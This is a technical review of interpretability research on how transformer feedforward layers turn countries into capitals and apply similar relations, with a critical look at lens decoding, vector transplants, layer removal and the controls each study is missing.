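A layer's output can also decode to meaningful words when the layer isn't responsible for the answer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that decoding a component's output assumes that the component acts directly on the prediction. If later components transform that output first, or if it mainly changes where later heads attend, the decoded tokens are a side effect, and a plausible list of words can be misleading. Decoding alone therefore can't establish whether a layer is responsible, even if the decoded words are meaningful or there are none.

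Decoding is still useful. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examined the same feedforward layer of GPT-2 small on a different task, completing a span of years with a later year. It decoded the contributions of individual neurons in layer 10, then measured them again by path patching along the direct route to the output. The two methods gave essentially the same results, differing only in magnitude.

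### Splitting the output into old and new parts

Lv and colleagues suspected that the layer's output mixes two things: changes in the strength of vectors that were already in the stream, and a new contribution from the layer itself. To separate them, they approximated the feedforward output by a weighted sum of the layer's 12 head outputs, the incoming stream and a constant vector:

$$\tilde{o} = b + \sum_{h=0}^{11} w_h\, a_h + w_r\, x_{\text{pre}}$$

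Each weight $w$ is a single number, so the weighted terms can only strengthen or weaken what is already there. The intercept $b$ has 768 entries, like every stream vector in GPT-2 small, and is the same for every prompt. The team fitted the weights and $b$ for each layer by minimising the squared error.

In layer 9, head L9H8 got the highest weight, 0.08, while most heads got negative weights, as low as −0.64. Lv's team concludes that the feedforward layer there works like a filter, damping most heads so that the country stands out. The country would stand out mainly because other heads are damped, since a weight of 0.08 strengthens L9H8's output by only 8%.

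To check the fit, the team replaced the feedforward outputs in all layers with their approximations. The model's predictions shifted by a KL divergence of 0.21 (zero would mean identical predictions), and the capital's average score, about 13, changed by only 0.07. This is a fair test of whether the approximation preserves the behaviour on these prompts. It would be more informative with a baseline in which each layer outputs its own average, because much of the success may come from the constant $b$ alone.

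A second check overstates how good the fit is. Lv's team reports an error of 0.98% in layer 10, which is the root mean squared error divided by the length of the output vector. This divides an error per entry by the length of the whole vector. If the mean is taken over the 768 entries, as in standard software, the length of the error vector is $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$ times the root mean squared error, or about 27% of the output's length. The weights in layer 10 are also less stable than those in layer 9. Across four fits to different parts of the data, one head's weight ranged from −0.33 to −1.43. Since $b$ includes the average of what the weighted terms leave over, it changes when the weights do.

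### What the projected intercept can show

The argument about capitals rests on the direction of $b$. For a country and its capital, the two unembedding vectors span a plane in the 768-dimensional space. Lv and colleagues projected vectors onto that plane with

$$P = M(M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top, \qquad M = [\,u_{\text{argument}},\; u_{\text{answer}}\,]$$

and compared the results with $u_{\text{answer}} - u_{\text{argument}}$, the direction that leads from country to capital. The projection of the whole output had a cosine of 0.361 with this direction, and the projection of the intercept had one of 0.946. They conclude that the layer applies the function by adding $b$, which pushes the stream from the country towards the capital.

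A cosine of 0.946 is weaker evidence in a plane than it would be in the full space. Projecting the output onto the plane discards 766 of its 768 dimensions, and the cosine doesn't depend on how much of the output's length remains. The cosines of the whole output suggest that only about 5% of its length lies in the plane, which is about what a random vector would keep ($\sqrt{2/768}$). A random direction in the plane has a probability of $\arccos(c)/\pi$ of reaching a cosine of at least $c$ with a given direction. For 0.946, which corresponds to an angle of 19 degrees, this is about one in ten.

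The following table lists the team's values for the projected intercept, with that chance calculated for a single pair of words.

| Model and task | Layer | Cosine | Random directions at least as close |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, capitals | 10 | 0.946 | 11% |
| GPT-2 small, capitals, reworded prompts | 10 | 0.944 | 11% |
| GPT-2 small, developers of products | 8 | 0.635 | 28% |
| GPT-2 medium, capitals | 15 | 0.661 | 27% |
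| GPT-2 large, capitals | 27 | 0.821 | 19% |
| Llama-2-7B, capitals | 19 | 0.882 | 16% |
| Llama-2-7B, capitals | 22 | 0.772 | 22% |
| OPT-1.3B, capital of England | 20 | 0.1 | 47% |

So none of these values would mean much for one country, but they could mean a great deal over 15. The intercept is the same for every country while the plane changes, so a random vector would point towards the capital in some planes and away from it in others. Lv's team doesn't say how it combined the countries, but the results for GPT-2 medium suggest that it averaged them. The highest value in any of that model's 24 layers was 0.661. If each value came from a single country, 24 random directions would almost certainly include one that pointed more closely towards the capital.

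An average of 0.946 would require a high value for nearly every country. That is good evidence that the direction of $b$ isn't an accident of one pair, but it is weaker than 15 independent tests would be, because the steps from countries to capitals resemble one another, as the word2vec analogies showed. A vector that happens to suit France will tend to suit Italy as well. Comparing each country's value with the values for random vectors and for intercepts from unrelated tasks would show how unusual the result is.

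In GPT-2 medium, the crossover had already indicated layer 15 before the intercept there turned out to be the best aligned, so the two measurements support each other. In GPT-2 large, the capital first overtook the country at layer 22, but the team moved the switch to layer 27, partly because the intercept was best aligned there. The cosine of 0.821 therefore can't count as a successful prediction, though the fall in the country's probability at layer 27 is independent support.

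OPT-1.3B doesn't fit the account. On a prompt about the capital of England, the intercept in layer 20 pointed from "England" towards "not", with a cosine of 0.778, and hardly towards "London". Lv's team explains that the layer replaces a likely wrong answer with a safe word, and that "London" gains as a by-product. But this contradicts their own table, where "London" falls from 4.17% to 3.21% and "England" rises from 67.40% to 74.40%. The columns may contain an error. This is also only one prompt, and the team says that feedforward layers need case-by-case study.

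The team subtracted the intercept $b$ in the last layer of GPT-2 small, and the correct capital became more probable. They did not subtract the one in layer 10, where the switch happens, to see whether the country then stays on top. Until someone does, the readings around layer 10 are the firmer evidence that its feedforward output reverses the order of country and capital. The projection only suggests which part of that output is responsible.

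### Down to single neurons

A feedforward layer's output is a weighted sum of stored vectors, and a few of them might be enough to turn the argument into the answer. A neuron is one stored vector together with the key that sets its coefficient. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer. Since 2025, several groups have looked for neurons that help a model apply a given relation, mostly in the larger Llama models.

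In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 12 relations in Llama-2, such as the one between companies and their chief executives. For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their activity separated prompts about it from prompts about the others, then switched off the top 3,000 by setting them to zero. Accuracy fell for most relations, even on prompts about people and companies that weren't used to select the neurons, whereas switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. So some neurons respond to the relation independently of the argument. The effect was usually partial and spread over many neurons. Switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy from 80% to 50% for stars and their constellations, but accuracy for people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 were switched off.

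This bears on capitals only indirectly. The 12 relations include neither capital cities nor past tenses. Liu and colleagues also averaged each neuron's activity over all the words of the prompt, so a neuron could qualify by responding to the question even if it contributed nothing at the last position, where the answer appears.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a task closer to the original one. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the top five scores from its activity and how steeply the scores changed with that activity. Filtering by these estimates left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups with labels such as "Texas" and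 "say a capital". Changing the strength of each group in the model itself changed the top prediction for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group produced the capitals of other states.

One neuron in layer 23 of 32 stood out. Its machine-written description is the word "is" in phrases about state capitals, so it seems to respond to the relation rather than to any particular state. Arora and colleagues rescaled its activity between zero and twice the normal value on 50 questions about state capitals. In most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state. Changing the strength of a single stored vector thus returned the model from the answer to the argument in these cases, the reverse of the switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

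This is the strongest evidence that a small part of a feedforward layer can control the step from argument to answer in a more recent model. It doesn't show that the neuron performs the step alone. The rest of the network was still pushing towards the capital or the state, and the neuron may have decided between two answers that were already close, as the fifth layer did in the example above. The neuron's label may also be incomplete. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, observe that most neurons mix several concepts. Their method splits a neuron's weights into directions that each favour or suppress a small set of tokens, and removing one direction switches off one of the neuron's functions while leaving others intact. They tested it on randomly sampled neurons in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, not specifically on neurons that deal with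 capitals.

Some questions about capitals may involve no switch from argument to answer. *MicroLens* (2026) applied the plain and the Jacobian lens to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on the same kind of two-step question. For cities in the United States, the state became readable before the capital at the last position. For Dallas, "Texas" appeared three layers before "Austin". For cities elsewhere, the Jacobian lens showed the capital at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, as if the model had memorised the pairing of city and capital. Those cases have no crossover to trace to a sublayer.

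Even where the state was readable before the answer, swapping it for another state at the last position did not change the answer. Copying the whole residual stream vector from another prompt did, once the state had reached that position. The later layers therefore use more than the part of the stream that decodes to "Texas", and the same could be true of "Poland" in GPT2-Medium.

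## Moving the update into unrelated prompts

Reading the stream around layer 19 of GPT2-Medium shows that the feedforward output $o_{19}$ turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" on one prompt. The vector might encode the relation "capital of", or something specific to Poland, Warsaw, or the wording of the question. Merullo and colleagues tested this by inserting the vector into prompts unrelated to capitals.

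### The procedure

1. Run GPT2-Medium on the question about Poland, with the French example in front, and save the output of feedforward layer 19 at the last position.
2. Build a meaningless prompt from three random words and a country, repeat the pattern, and stop just before the country is due again: "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free".
3. Run the unchanged model on this prompt and record the rank of "Beijing" after each layer by early decoding.
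4. Run the model again, replace the outputs of feedforward layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, and record the rank again.

The repetition makes the model predict "China", so the argument is the top token decoded from the residual stream, as "Poland" was before layer 19. Nothing in the text relates to capitals.

Merullo's team also saved a vector for each of the other two tasks, using the prompts for turning "brown" into "Brown" and "abolish" into "abolished". They tested each vector on the kind of word it came from and on a less familiar kind: US states for the capitals vector, 100 words that aren't colours for the uppercasing vector, and 128 irregular verbs for the past-tense vector.

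The paper often describes this as adding $o_{19}$ to a stream that represents "China", but the experiment does more than that. Write $o^*$ for the saved vector, and $a_\ell$ and $o_\ell$ for the attention and feedforward outputs of layer $\ell$. On the nonsense prompt, the unchanged model ends with

$$x_{23} = x_{17} + \sum_{\ell=18}^{23} (a_\ell + o_\ell)$$

and the altered model ends with

$$\tilde{x}_{23} = x_{17} + \sum_{\ell=18}^{23} \tilde{a}_\ell + 6\,o^*$$

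The intervention adds six copies of the vector and removes the six layers' own feedforward outputs. The attention outputs also change from layer 19 onwards (hence the tilde), because attention there takes the altered stream as input. Any of these changes could affect the rank of "Beijing". The paper doesn't specify whether the intervention adds the vector at every position of the prompt or only at the last, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the published code.

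### How often the answer comes out

In the China example, "Beijing" rose to the top rank. The table gives the results over all items. Its ranks are mean reciprocal ranks converted back into ranks, which introduces distortions. Where the paper gives only one figure per task, the table lists it beside the familiar items.

| Test items | Rank of answer, unchanged model | Rank with transplant | Answer on top | No real effect |
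|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 10th | 3rd | 21.3% | 37% |
| US state capitals | 17th | 4th | – | 20% |
| Uppercasing, colour words | 5th | – | 53.5% | 4% |
| Uppercasing, other words | – | – | – | 5% |
| Past tense, regular verbs | 7th | 3rd | 7.8% | 19% |
| Past tense, irregular verbs | 6th | 3rd | – | 22% |

World capitals and regular verbs both end up "3rd", but they get there differently. A mean reciprocal rank of about 0.33 with 21.3% of the answers on top leaves an average of

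$$\frac{0.33 - 0.213}{0.787} \approx 0.15$$

for the remaining capitals, which corresponds to about 7th place. The same sum for past tenses gives 0.28, or between 3rd and 4th place. So the past tense seldom wins but usually comes close, while a capital often either wins or stays well down the list.

The past-tense vector came from "abolished", but it improved results for irregular verbs almost as much as for regular ones. It must therefore do more than promote words ending in "-ed", which would not help with a verb like "go".

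In more than a third of the world capitals, the transplant had no real effect. The country usually remained the top prediction, and sometimes an unrelated city replaced it, as when the model gave Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT2-Medium only weakly associates some countries with their capitals because they rarely appear in its training text. The lower failure rate for US states fits this explanation, since most of them appear often in English text. One could check this directly by first asking the model the ordinary question and then counting only the capitals it answers correctly. The paper's averages cover all items, and no vector can bring out a fact the model never learned, so 21.3% may understate how well the transplant works on facts the model has learned.

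Vienna is the wrong answer, but it is still a capital, as we would expect if the vector raises the scores of many capitals and the stream determines which one scores highest. The paper doesn't report the rank of "Warsaw" in these runs, which would help show whether a vector saved from the Poland prompt also favors Warsaw in particular.

### Words that split into several tokens

Merullo and colleagues found that moving the update into an unrelated prompt works less well when the tokenizer splits the capitalised word. They inserted the uppercasing vector for 100 words whose capitalised form is a single token and 100 whose capitalised form is several tokens. The correct first token became less probable in the second group. They suggest that the model is less likely to have learned a regular mapping from "purple" to a piece as ambiguous as "Pur".

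Rarity could also explain part of the difference. The tokenizer splits words because they are uncommon in the training text, and the paper doesn't mention matching the two groups for frequency. A model may have learned less about the capitalised forms of rare words.

They ran this comparison only for uppercasing, but the problem is probably worse for place names, because the name of the country or state can also be split into several tokens. The nonsense prompt stops just before the country, so the model predicts only the country's first token. The United States, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates all share the first token "United", so the information that separates Washington from London must be elsewhere in the stream. Ten of the fifty US states, or 20%, have two-word names, and four of those start with "New". The transplant also had no real effect on 20% of state capitals.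 The paper doesn't list the states that failed, so the match may be a coincidence, but it would be easy to check.

### One layer or six, adding or replacing

Merullo's team chose layers 18 to 23 by trial and error. They call the choice a hyperparameter, a setting picked by hand, and report that it "leads to good results". When they replaced a single layer, the answer moved up the ranking but didn't reach the top, and the gain was about the same for each layer from 18 to 23. In the version published in 2024, they plotted the score gap between "Warsaw" and "Poland" after each layer. The gap rises gradually, which supports their idea that the model makes several similar updates in a row.

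No layers follow layer 23, so a vector inserted there can only change the scores directly, by about $u_w \cdot o^*$ for each token $w$. A vector inserted at layer 18 passes through five more layers but did not help more. This suggests that the later layers contribute little to the effect, and that the vector works mainly by adding a fixed amount to each token's score.

One copy of the vector completed the switch in the Poland prompt, but the nonsense prompt gets six. The nonsense prompt already contains the same pattern twice, so "China" probably has a much larger lead over "Beijing" than "Poland" had over "Warsaw", and a larger lead takes more copies to overcome. The share of answers that reach the top therefore depends on how strongly the prompt favours the argument and how many copies are added, as well as on the vector, so the 21.3% isn't a fixed property of $o_{19}$.

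Since the experimenters chose the layers by looking at results, they should ideally have chosen them on some items and measured success on others. The paper doesn't mention such a split. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that several later methods use a separate set of 32 labelled examples to choose the layer or the attention heads. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), which also extracts a vector from a single prompt, reports the best accuracy over all combinations of layer and strength. That figure shows the best a vector can do, but it overstates the accuracy to expect from a setting chosen in advance. The bias in the capitals result is probably small, because there were 248 places and only a few settings to choose from.

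Many later methods add a vector to the stream and leave the model's own layers in place. *Implicit In-context Learning* (2024) mixes the two with adjustable weights:

$$\lambda c + \beta a$$

where $c$ is a vector extracted from worked examples and $a$ is the model's own output at that point. This method scored 70.27 when it used only feedforward outputs and 75.12 when it used attention outputs too, so the feedforward layers supplied most of what transferred. Mixing avoids the main ambiguity of the 2023 design, because no layer loses its own output unless $\beta$ is zero.

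One could also save the outputs of all six layers on the Poland prompt and insert each one at its own layer, instead of inserting $o_{19}$ six times. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compared the equivalent choices for attention heads. Inserting each head's vector at its own head gave an average score of 0.570, against 0.442 for adding their sum to the residual stream in one place. Separate insertion may also work better for feedforward layers, though the six saved outputs would carry more information specific to Warsaw.

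### Questions without a worked example

Merullo and colleagues also tried the vector on the ordinary question, "What is the capital of Poland?", without the French example. The unchanged model named the right capital immediately in 5.6% of cases. With the saved vector in place of feedforward layers 19 to 23, this rose to 33.0%.

The gain is much larger than for past tenses, where the transplant without an example raised accuracy to only about 4.2% above the one-shot result. The past-tense prompt makes the expected format clearer. "Today I abolish. Yesterday I" almost has to continue with a verb, while a question about a capital can also be answered with a full sentence. Merullo's team draws this contrast and presents the result as a way of steering the model towards an immediate answer. Lv and colleagues reached a similar view of worked examples in GPT-2 small. They found that without examples,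 the model tends to continue "The capital of X is" with a safe choice such as "not", and that examples seem to make it recognise that a capital's name should follow.

The zero-shot result is weaker evidence for a "capital of" vector than the nonsense prompts are, because the question already contains the words "capital of". The vector may only have to make the model give the name at that point, and it was saved from a prompt in which the model was about to do so.

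### Weaker results in GPT-J

The team repeated the nonsense-prompt experiment on GPT-J, extracting the vectors from the same three prompts. Uppercasing again worked very well, but the other two tasks improved only a little. The published plot for capitals only goes up to a mean reciprocal rank of 0.12, so even with the transplant the average was no better than about 8th place. The plot for past tenses goes up to 0.20, or 5th place.

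Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may solve these tasks in a less general way, or that the experiment may need different layers and source prompts in each model. GPT-J's design gives some support to the second explanation. It computes a layer's attention and feedforward outputs in parallel from the same input, so, unlike in GPT-2, a feedforward layer can't use what attention has just added in that layer.

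GPT-J has a vector for capitals that works in unrelated prompts, but researchers found it in the outputs of attention heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) combined the outputs of selected heads into one vector and added it while GPT-J was continuing ordinary sentences. After "If you ever travel to Italy, you have to visit", the unchanged model wrote about Florence, but with the vector it wrote "Rome". With the vector, it also continued "When you think of Netherlands" with Amsterdam. The weak result for GPT-J's feedforward layers therefore doesn't mean the model lacks a reusable representation of "capital of".

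The detailed evidence for a reusable feedforward vector for capitals comes from one small model. Merullo's team argues that a single positive example is often enough for a proof of concept. One example can show that such a mechanism is possible, but GPT-J is a reason not to assume it is common.

### Three missing controls

The only control in the transplant experiment is the unchanged model on the same prompt. This control shows that the intervention causes the rise of "Beijing" but not which part of the intervention is responsible, so three other comparisons are needed.

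Setting the six feedforward outputs to zero, without putting anything in their place, could also raise "Beijing". Lv's group found that the last feedforward layer of GPT-2 small favours very common words. If the same is true of GPT2-Medium, and some of the tokens ranked above "Beijing" are commas and articles, then removing that layer would move "Beijing" up the list. The average capital starts at about 10th place, so only a few tokens have to fall below it for the result to look impressive. Merullo and colleagues ran a similar control in a separate experiment on the colour puzzles, where the uppercasing vector did far better than empty layers, but they report nothing comparable for capitals.

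**A random vector of the same length** would show whether any large disturbance of the late layers raises words related to the argument. It probably doesn't, because in a space of 1,024 dimensions a random direction has a cosine of about 0.03, positive or negative, with any given unembedding vector, and is as likely to lower "Beijing" as to raise it. But the control is easy to run, and random vectors can have an effect. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) shifted the stream of Qwen2.5-1.5B while training it on invented facts, then tested whether it could recall them from a new wording. A random shift raised accuracy from 48.2% to 72.2%, compared with 99.3% for the intended shift.

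A tougher test would use the average output of layer 19 over ordinary text, because part of what a layer adds is much the same on any input, and a transplant moves that part too. The study of attention mean fields shows how misleading this shared part can be. Attention heads picked by the size of their outputs gave vectors that never produced a capital. Subtracting each head's average output on ordinary text before picking led to useful heads.

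**An update vector from another task** is the most important of the three, because it tests whether $o_{19}$ carries "capital of" or something less specific, such as "a word closely associated with this one", which could also lead from China to Beijing. Merullo's team already had three vectors and three sets of prompts, so it could have tried every vector on every set. A vector from the question "What is the currency of Poland?" would be a better match, because the question has the same format and the same country. The claim about capitals would fail if that vector raised "Beijing" as much as $o_{19}$ did, and would be much stronger if it raised the yuan instead.

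Jang and colleagues ran controls of this kind on a different transplant, and their results show that such controls can matter a lot. They trained Pythia-410M, an open model from 2023, on invented countries and capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed "The capital of X is" almost perfectly but failed every time on "- Capital of X:". To fix this, they copied the stream at the last position of a prompt ending in "is" to the same place in the failing prompt. The table shows accuracy by source prompt and by the layer the vector enters.

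| Source of the vector | Entering layer 4 | Entering layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the same country | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Capital of another country | 95.1% | 70.1% |
| "The currency of X is" | 94.6% | 75.7% |
| "The population of X is" | 92.8% | 73.5% |
| "The weather today is" | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| Random vector of equal length | 0% | 0% |

The vector mostly carried a cue that made the model produce a fact it already had, and the words "Capital of X" in the prompt determined which fact. A vector from a question about currency or population worked nearly as well as one from a question about capitals, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B even the vector from the sentence about the weather raised accuracy to about 99%. In the first two rows and the last, the vector works across countries and a random vector doesn't, but those results alone don't establish that the vector carries "capital of".

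Jang's experiment differs from Merullo's in that it replaced the whole stream vector in an early layer, rather than feedforward outputs in late ones, and a random vector is an easy control to beat when it overwrites everything at that position. Still, the same explanation could account for the zero-shot gain from 5.6% to 33.0%, since the question there also names the relation. It is much less able to explain the results on the nonsense prompts, which never mention capitals. When "Beijing" ranks first on these prompts, something in the vector has to favour it over other words associated with China, such as "Chinese". A vector from the wrong task would probably do worse here, but without that control we can't tell how much of the rise from 10th to 3rd place is specific to capitals.

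No later paper appears to have run the three controls on the original experiment or repeated the experiment on a newer model. Lv's group repeated the layer-by-layer readings but not the transplant. Feucht and colleagues did their arithmetic on finished vectors outside the network and didn't insert the offset into the model while it was making a prediction.

*MicroLens* recently tested the reverse exchange, which keeps the relation and changes the argument. It gave Gemma-3-4B the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and replaced "Texas" with "California" in the residual stream at the word "Dallas". The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model therefore applied the same relation to a new argument, as GPT2-Medium did with China, but the test doesn't show whether a feedforward layer supplied the relation.

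## Removing feedforward layers: recall compared with copying

Merullo and colleagues tested whether a model needs its feedforward layers to answer an ordinary question. Producing "Beijing" in a meaningless prompt with a saved vector doesn't show that the layers are needed. They removed feedforward layers and counted the answers that stayed correct. They compared recall tasks, which they call abstractive, with copying tasks, which they call extractive.

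### Two versions of the same question

For capitals, the recall version contains an example, Somalia and Mogadishu, followed by a question about Poland. The copying version adds two sentences before the same text: "The capital of Somalia is Mogadishu. The capital of Poland is Warsaw."

The two versions of the colour puzzle differ only in whether the worked example's answer is capitalised. If it is "Silver", the model should answer "Brown", a token that doesn't occur in the prompt. If it is "silver", the model should answer "brown", which it can copy from the description of the sheet of paper.

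Early decoding of GPT2-Medium shows "Warsaw" replacing "Poland" as the top token at layer 19 in the recall version of the Poland question. In the copying version, "Warsaw" ranks first from layer 16 onwards and "Poland" never does. Averaged over all capitals, this crossover from country to capital also disappears when the prompt contains the answer. The colour puzzles can't be used for the same comparison, because "brown" is both the argument and the answer in their copying version.

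### Removing layers from the top down

A removed feedforward layer adds nothing to the residual stream, while the attention in the same layer keeps working. If every feedforward layer from layer $k$ upwards is gone, the model ends with

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_k + \sum_{\ell \ge k} \tilde{a}_\ell$$

where $x_k$ is the stream entering layer $k$. The attention outputs have a tilde because their input has changed too. In GPT2-Medium, Merullo's team first removed the top five feedforward layers, then the top ten, and so on. The first block already includes layer 19, which turned "Poland" into "Warsaw".

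The team removed up to 24 feedforward layers from BLOOM, a 70-layer model, which took out 39 billion of its 176 billion parameters. Accuracy on the colour puzzles then fell by 17% in the copying version and by 73% in the recall version, where only 1% of the answers were still right. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative falls, but the 73% must be in points, because a relative fall of that size ending at 1% would mean that BLOOM started below 4% and could hardly do the task even with all its layers. In points, it started at about 74%. The 17% is presumably in points too. In all six models, recall accuracy dropped far earlier than copying accuracy, on both colours and capitals.

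The colour puzzles are the better controlled of the two comparisons because both versions require the model to find the right object among five. A network too damaged to do that would fail at both, so BLOOM seems to have lost mainly the ability to turn "brown" into "Brown". However, the copying version is a lenient test, because a model that always repeated the colour as written, whatever the worked example showed, would get every copying puzzle right and every recall puzzle wrong.

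The copying version of the capitals question gives away the answer, and Merullo's team acknowledges that this makes it much easier.

### Putting one vector back

The team also tried to restore GPT2-Medium's performance after removing the top third of its feedforward layers, which hold about 20% of the model's parameters. They replaced each missing output with the same uppercasing vector, then repeated the test with the vector's sign reversed. The table shows the results for the recall version, with percentages converted to puzzles out of 200.

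| Top third of the feedforward layers | Accuracy | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 41% | 82 |
| Removed | 4.5% | 9 |
| Replaced by the uppercasing vector | 29.5% | 59 |
| Replaced by the reversed vector | 0% | 0 |

Adding the vector restored the right answer in 50 of the 73 puzzles that the model could no longer solve after the feedforward layers were removed. The vector is the same for every colour, so a constant could replace all the missing layers for most of these puzzles. In the copying version, where the right answer is in lower case, adding the vector hurt performance more than subtracting it did.

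This is stronger evidence than the removal alone, because it shows what the missing layers had to supply. It also helps with the worry that removing layers changes the size of the stream. The vector and its reverse have the same length but gave opposite results, so the direction must matter. A random vector of the same length would be a more neutral comparison than the reversed vector, which pushes towards lower case. The team reports this repair only for capital letters in one small model, which is probably the easiest case.

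### Would any damage cost recall first?

The final normalisation keeps every score unchanged if the whole stream shrinks evenly, but removing the late feedforward outputs shrinks it unevenly. The early layers and attention outputs then make up a larger share of the total, and the later attention layers receive mixtures that may never have occurred in training. This is why *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) prefers to replace the outputs of attention heads with their average rather than with zero. For the capitals test, the average would have to come from ordinary text, because an average over questions about capitals would preserve a constant "capital of" vector.

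The remaining layers may also compensate for the missing ones. Removing feedforward layers from the top down leaves only attention layers above the cut, so only those can compensate there. They can copy "Warsaw" again if it is in the prompt, but otherwise they can only use information that earlier layers have written at other positions. Copying could therefore still work even if the removed layers normally contribute to it.

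A simpler explanation is that copied answers have a larger lead over the alternatives. Suppose "Warsaw" scores 10 points above the second-ranked token when the prompt contains it and 2 points above when it doesn't. Any damage that reduces this lead by 5 points, wherever in the network it occurs, will then make the model fail at recall but still copy correctly.

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, also found that recall fails before copying, though the damage they did was much less targeted. They deleted weights from both attention and feedforward layers in models of up to 33 billion parameters, and measured how much they could delete before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value. The limit was about 30% of the weights for trivia questions without source text, 50% when the prompt contained the evidence, and 70% when the model had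 to follow a prompt that contradicted what it had learned. Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same pattern. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing whole layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B, including attention, also hurt answers less when the model had evidence to read.

So the order in which the two abilities fail isn't enough to link recall to feedforward layers. Jin's result doesn't rule out the link either, because feedforward layers hold most of the parameters, so most of the deleted weights probably came from them. Deleting weights only from attention would distinguish between the two explanations.

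In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) changed whether small instruction-tuned models copied or recalled an answer, without damaging the network. They computed the average difference in the stream between prompts with an irrelevant context and prompts with a relevant one, then added a multiple of it to the stream. A factor of −3 made the models copy a wrong answer from a vague sentence. Restoring the memorised answer took a factor of +30, which worked only at the position of the false answer and made the text much less fluent. This fits the idea that copying is more robust than recall. But the models had been instructed to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which probably contributed to the imbalance.

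### Attention heads that favour the memorised answer

A division of labour between feedforward layers and attention would be much more convincing if damaging attention had the opposite effect and impaired copying more than recall. Merullo's team reports no such test. Removing all attention would not test this, because without it neither "Warsaw" nor "Poland" could reach the end of the prompt.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, made recall and copying compete. Their prompts state a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital. For the output $h$ of each attention head, they computed

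$$(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}}) \cdot h$$

which is positive if the head favours the memorised answer. They then rescaled the most promising heads and kept the one that changed the most answers in each direction. In Pythia-1.4B, the head that favoured memorised capitals was head 7 in layer 15.

Over 62,992 combinations of countries and false capitals, the unchanged model gave the memorised capital 43% of the time and the false one from the prompt 26% of the time. Multiplying the output of a single attention head by a negative number reduced memorised answers to 4% and raised answers from the prompt to 86.2%. Recall of capitals therefore involves attention as well as feedforward layers. But the head may only be carrying a capital that earlier feedforward layers retrieved, so those layers may still store the fact.

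The intervention is stronger than removing the head, because a negative factor makes the head's output count against the memorised city. It also raised the number of answers that began with "The capital of" and the country's name from 7,961 to 57,440. Of those 57,440 answers, 92% gave the false capital. The model may have switched to repeating the sentence in the prompt, including the wrong city.

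The opposite change was harder, as strengthening the head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough because the facts depend on feedforward layers. Rescaling the head also failed to shift the model from one kind of answer to the other on a collection of facts from many domains. It made both kinds rarer, and the head's weights mainly promote geographical names.

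*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies which of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B have the attention that matters for copying without a conflict. The prompts contain a name such as Einstein and ask the model to repeat it. When the model could read the name only within a window of layers in the first half, it never succeeded. With a 12-layer window in the second half, it nearly always did. Blocking attention to the name harmed copying most in layers just past the middle and near the end.

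The feedforward layers kept running throughout the experiment, so it doesn't show whether copying works without them. When He and colleagues stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, the model often gave a different version of it, such as "J. R. R. Tolkien" where the prompt had only "Tolkien". The initials must have come from training, so this result doesn't cleanly separate copying from recall.

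### Newer tests of the division of labour

A far less disruptive version of the removal experiment changes only some of the feedforward weights instead of deleting whole layers. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited three late layers of OLMo-2 7B. They kept the weight directions that matter most for predicting ordinary text on average and removed those that matter only for a few inputs. The edited model kept 93–99% of its original accuracy on questions with a source text and 74–86% on questions without one. This supports the 2023 result in a newer model.

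But arithmetic declined even more, keeping only 66–74% of its original performance, although the numbers were in the prompt. The edit seems to separate widely shared skills from narrow ones, of which recall is only one. Among facts, accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

Researchers have also built models with a separate lookup memory for facts. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), switching off this memory left 29–44% of the original performance on factual questions, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. Such a model can therefore keep recall and copying largely separate, although the added memory isn't an ordinary feedforward layer. The paper also notes that switching off a part the model was trained with can introduce noise.

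In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) trained feedforward layers that take only the current token as input. Halving these layers' outputs cut scores much more on tasks classed as recall than on tasks classed as reasoning. The classification weakens this evidence. The largest fall in accuracy, 70%, came on a test that asks for the last word of a passage, which often appears earlier in the text. Scores on two of the four reasoning tests could hardly fall, because the full model scored only 52% on one, which has two options, and 62% on the other, about what it would get by always answering yes.

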